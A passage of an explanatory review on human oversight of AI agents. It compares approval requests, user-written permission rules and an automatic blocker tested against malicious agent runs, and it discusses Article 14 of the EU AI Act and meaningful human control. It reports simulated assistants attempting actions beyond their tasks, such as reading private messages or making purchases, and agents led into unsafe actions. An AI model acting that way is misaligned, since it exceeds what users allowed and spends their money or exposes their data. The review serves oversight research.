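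Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts to show their combined effect may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

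People also took at least twice as long over each decision with the fuller requests as with the short description, and rated their workload at 43 or 44 instead of 27. They refused slightly more safe actions too, which would matter more in ordinary use, where few actions are unsafe. If one action in 100 broke a restriction and people approved safe and unsafe actions at the same rates as in the experiment, those using the best version would refuse about 19 more safe actions for every additional unsafe one they stopped, compared with the short description. People would probably also become less careful if nearly every request were harmless.

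*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes reserving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. This would slow users down where mistakes do the most harm, but the design is untested.

Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic alternative. A program tracked where the contents of each file came from, and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or that it could not assess. In 120 malicious runs with each of two agents, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The scenarios were scripted, and the program normally had a complete record of what the agent did. When the record was incomplete, the agents completed only 77 percent of the legitimate tasks.

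### Rules that users set in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do, which could restore the intention cue without interrupting them over every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two kinds of approval request.

The study analysed data from 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: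 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided what needed approval | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action needed it | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions that the assistant asked about. Yet all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably.

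Approval fatigue alone does not explain this result, because people who wrote rules received fewer requests than people who approved every action. The rule writers may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did not test this explanation. Writing rules also saved little time. People took 129 seconds on average with rules, including setup, and 142 seconds when they approved every action, but the difference was not reliable.

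Approving an excess action was not always a mistake. A participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance the assistant offered, even though the task did not call for it. Thirty-one people had rules that made the assistant ask before calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them approved the call. Some members of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still differed reliably from the group that approved every action, but not from the group with AI review.

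### Article 14 and meaningful human control

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this role must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
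- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

An AI agent falls under Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The date now in force may therefore differ from the original one.

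The requirements on the list do not include feeling in control, and someone who feels in control may still misread the output or have no working way to override it. The participants who pressed a key while the computer stopped the circle would fail the override requirement, however highly they rated their control. Even people who can intervene may not do so when they should. Yan's participants could refuse any action the assistant asked about, but many approved actions that the user had not requested.

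In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for what it does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply both conditions to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

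Feeling in control does not satisfy either condition. Participants in the steering experiment by Wen and colleagues felt in control, but the computer did not track their reasons, because it would have ignored the same commands even if they had wanted to steer past the target. The tracing condition might still have been met because the researchers who built the system understood it, but not because the participants felt in control.

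The tracking condition covers broad aims as well as immediate instructions. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that responds well to every reason to brake or merge but ignores the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. They argue that people should specify an agent's rules, values and limits before it starts, say when it must ask for help, and revise these instructions after inspecting its work. People would then not have to approve each action.

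In Yan's experiment, people who could settle permissions in advance mostly chose to decide later, which is one difficulty with this proposal. But the test was limited, because participants had only four broad categories and could not revise their rules after seeing the results. With practice, they might have written stricter rules.

A person can also have meaningful control without feeling it. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the program blocked a file of raw invoice data because of the user's restriction, and it would have let the file through if the user had allowed raw data. If the user also understood what the program could miss and was in a position to answer for its use, both conditions for meaningful control could be met even though the user never saw the request.
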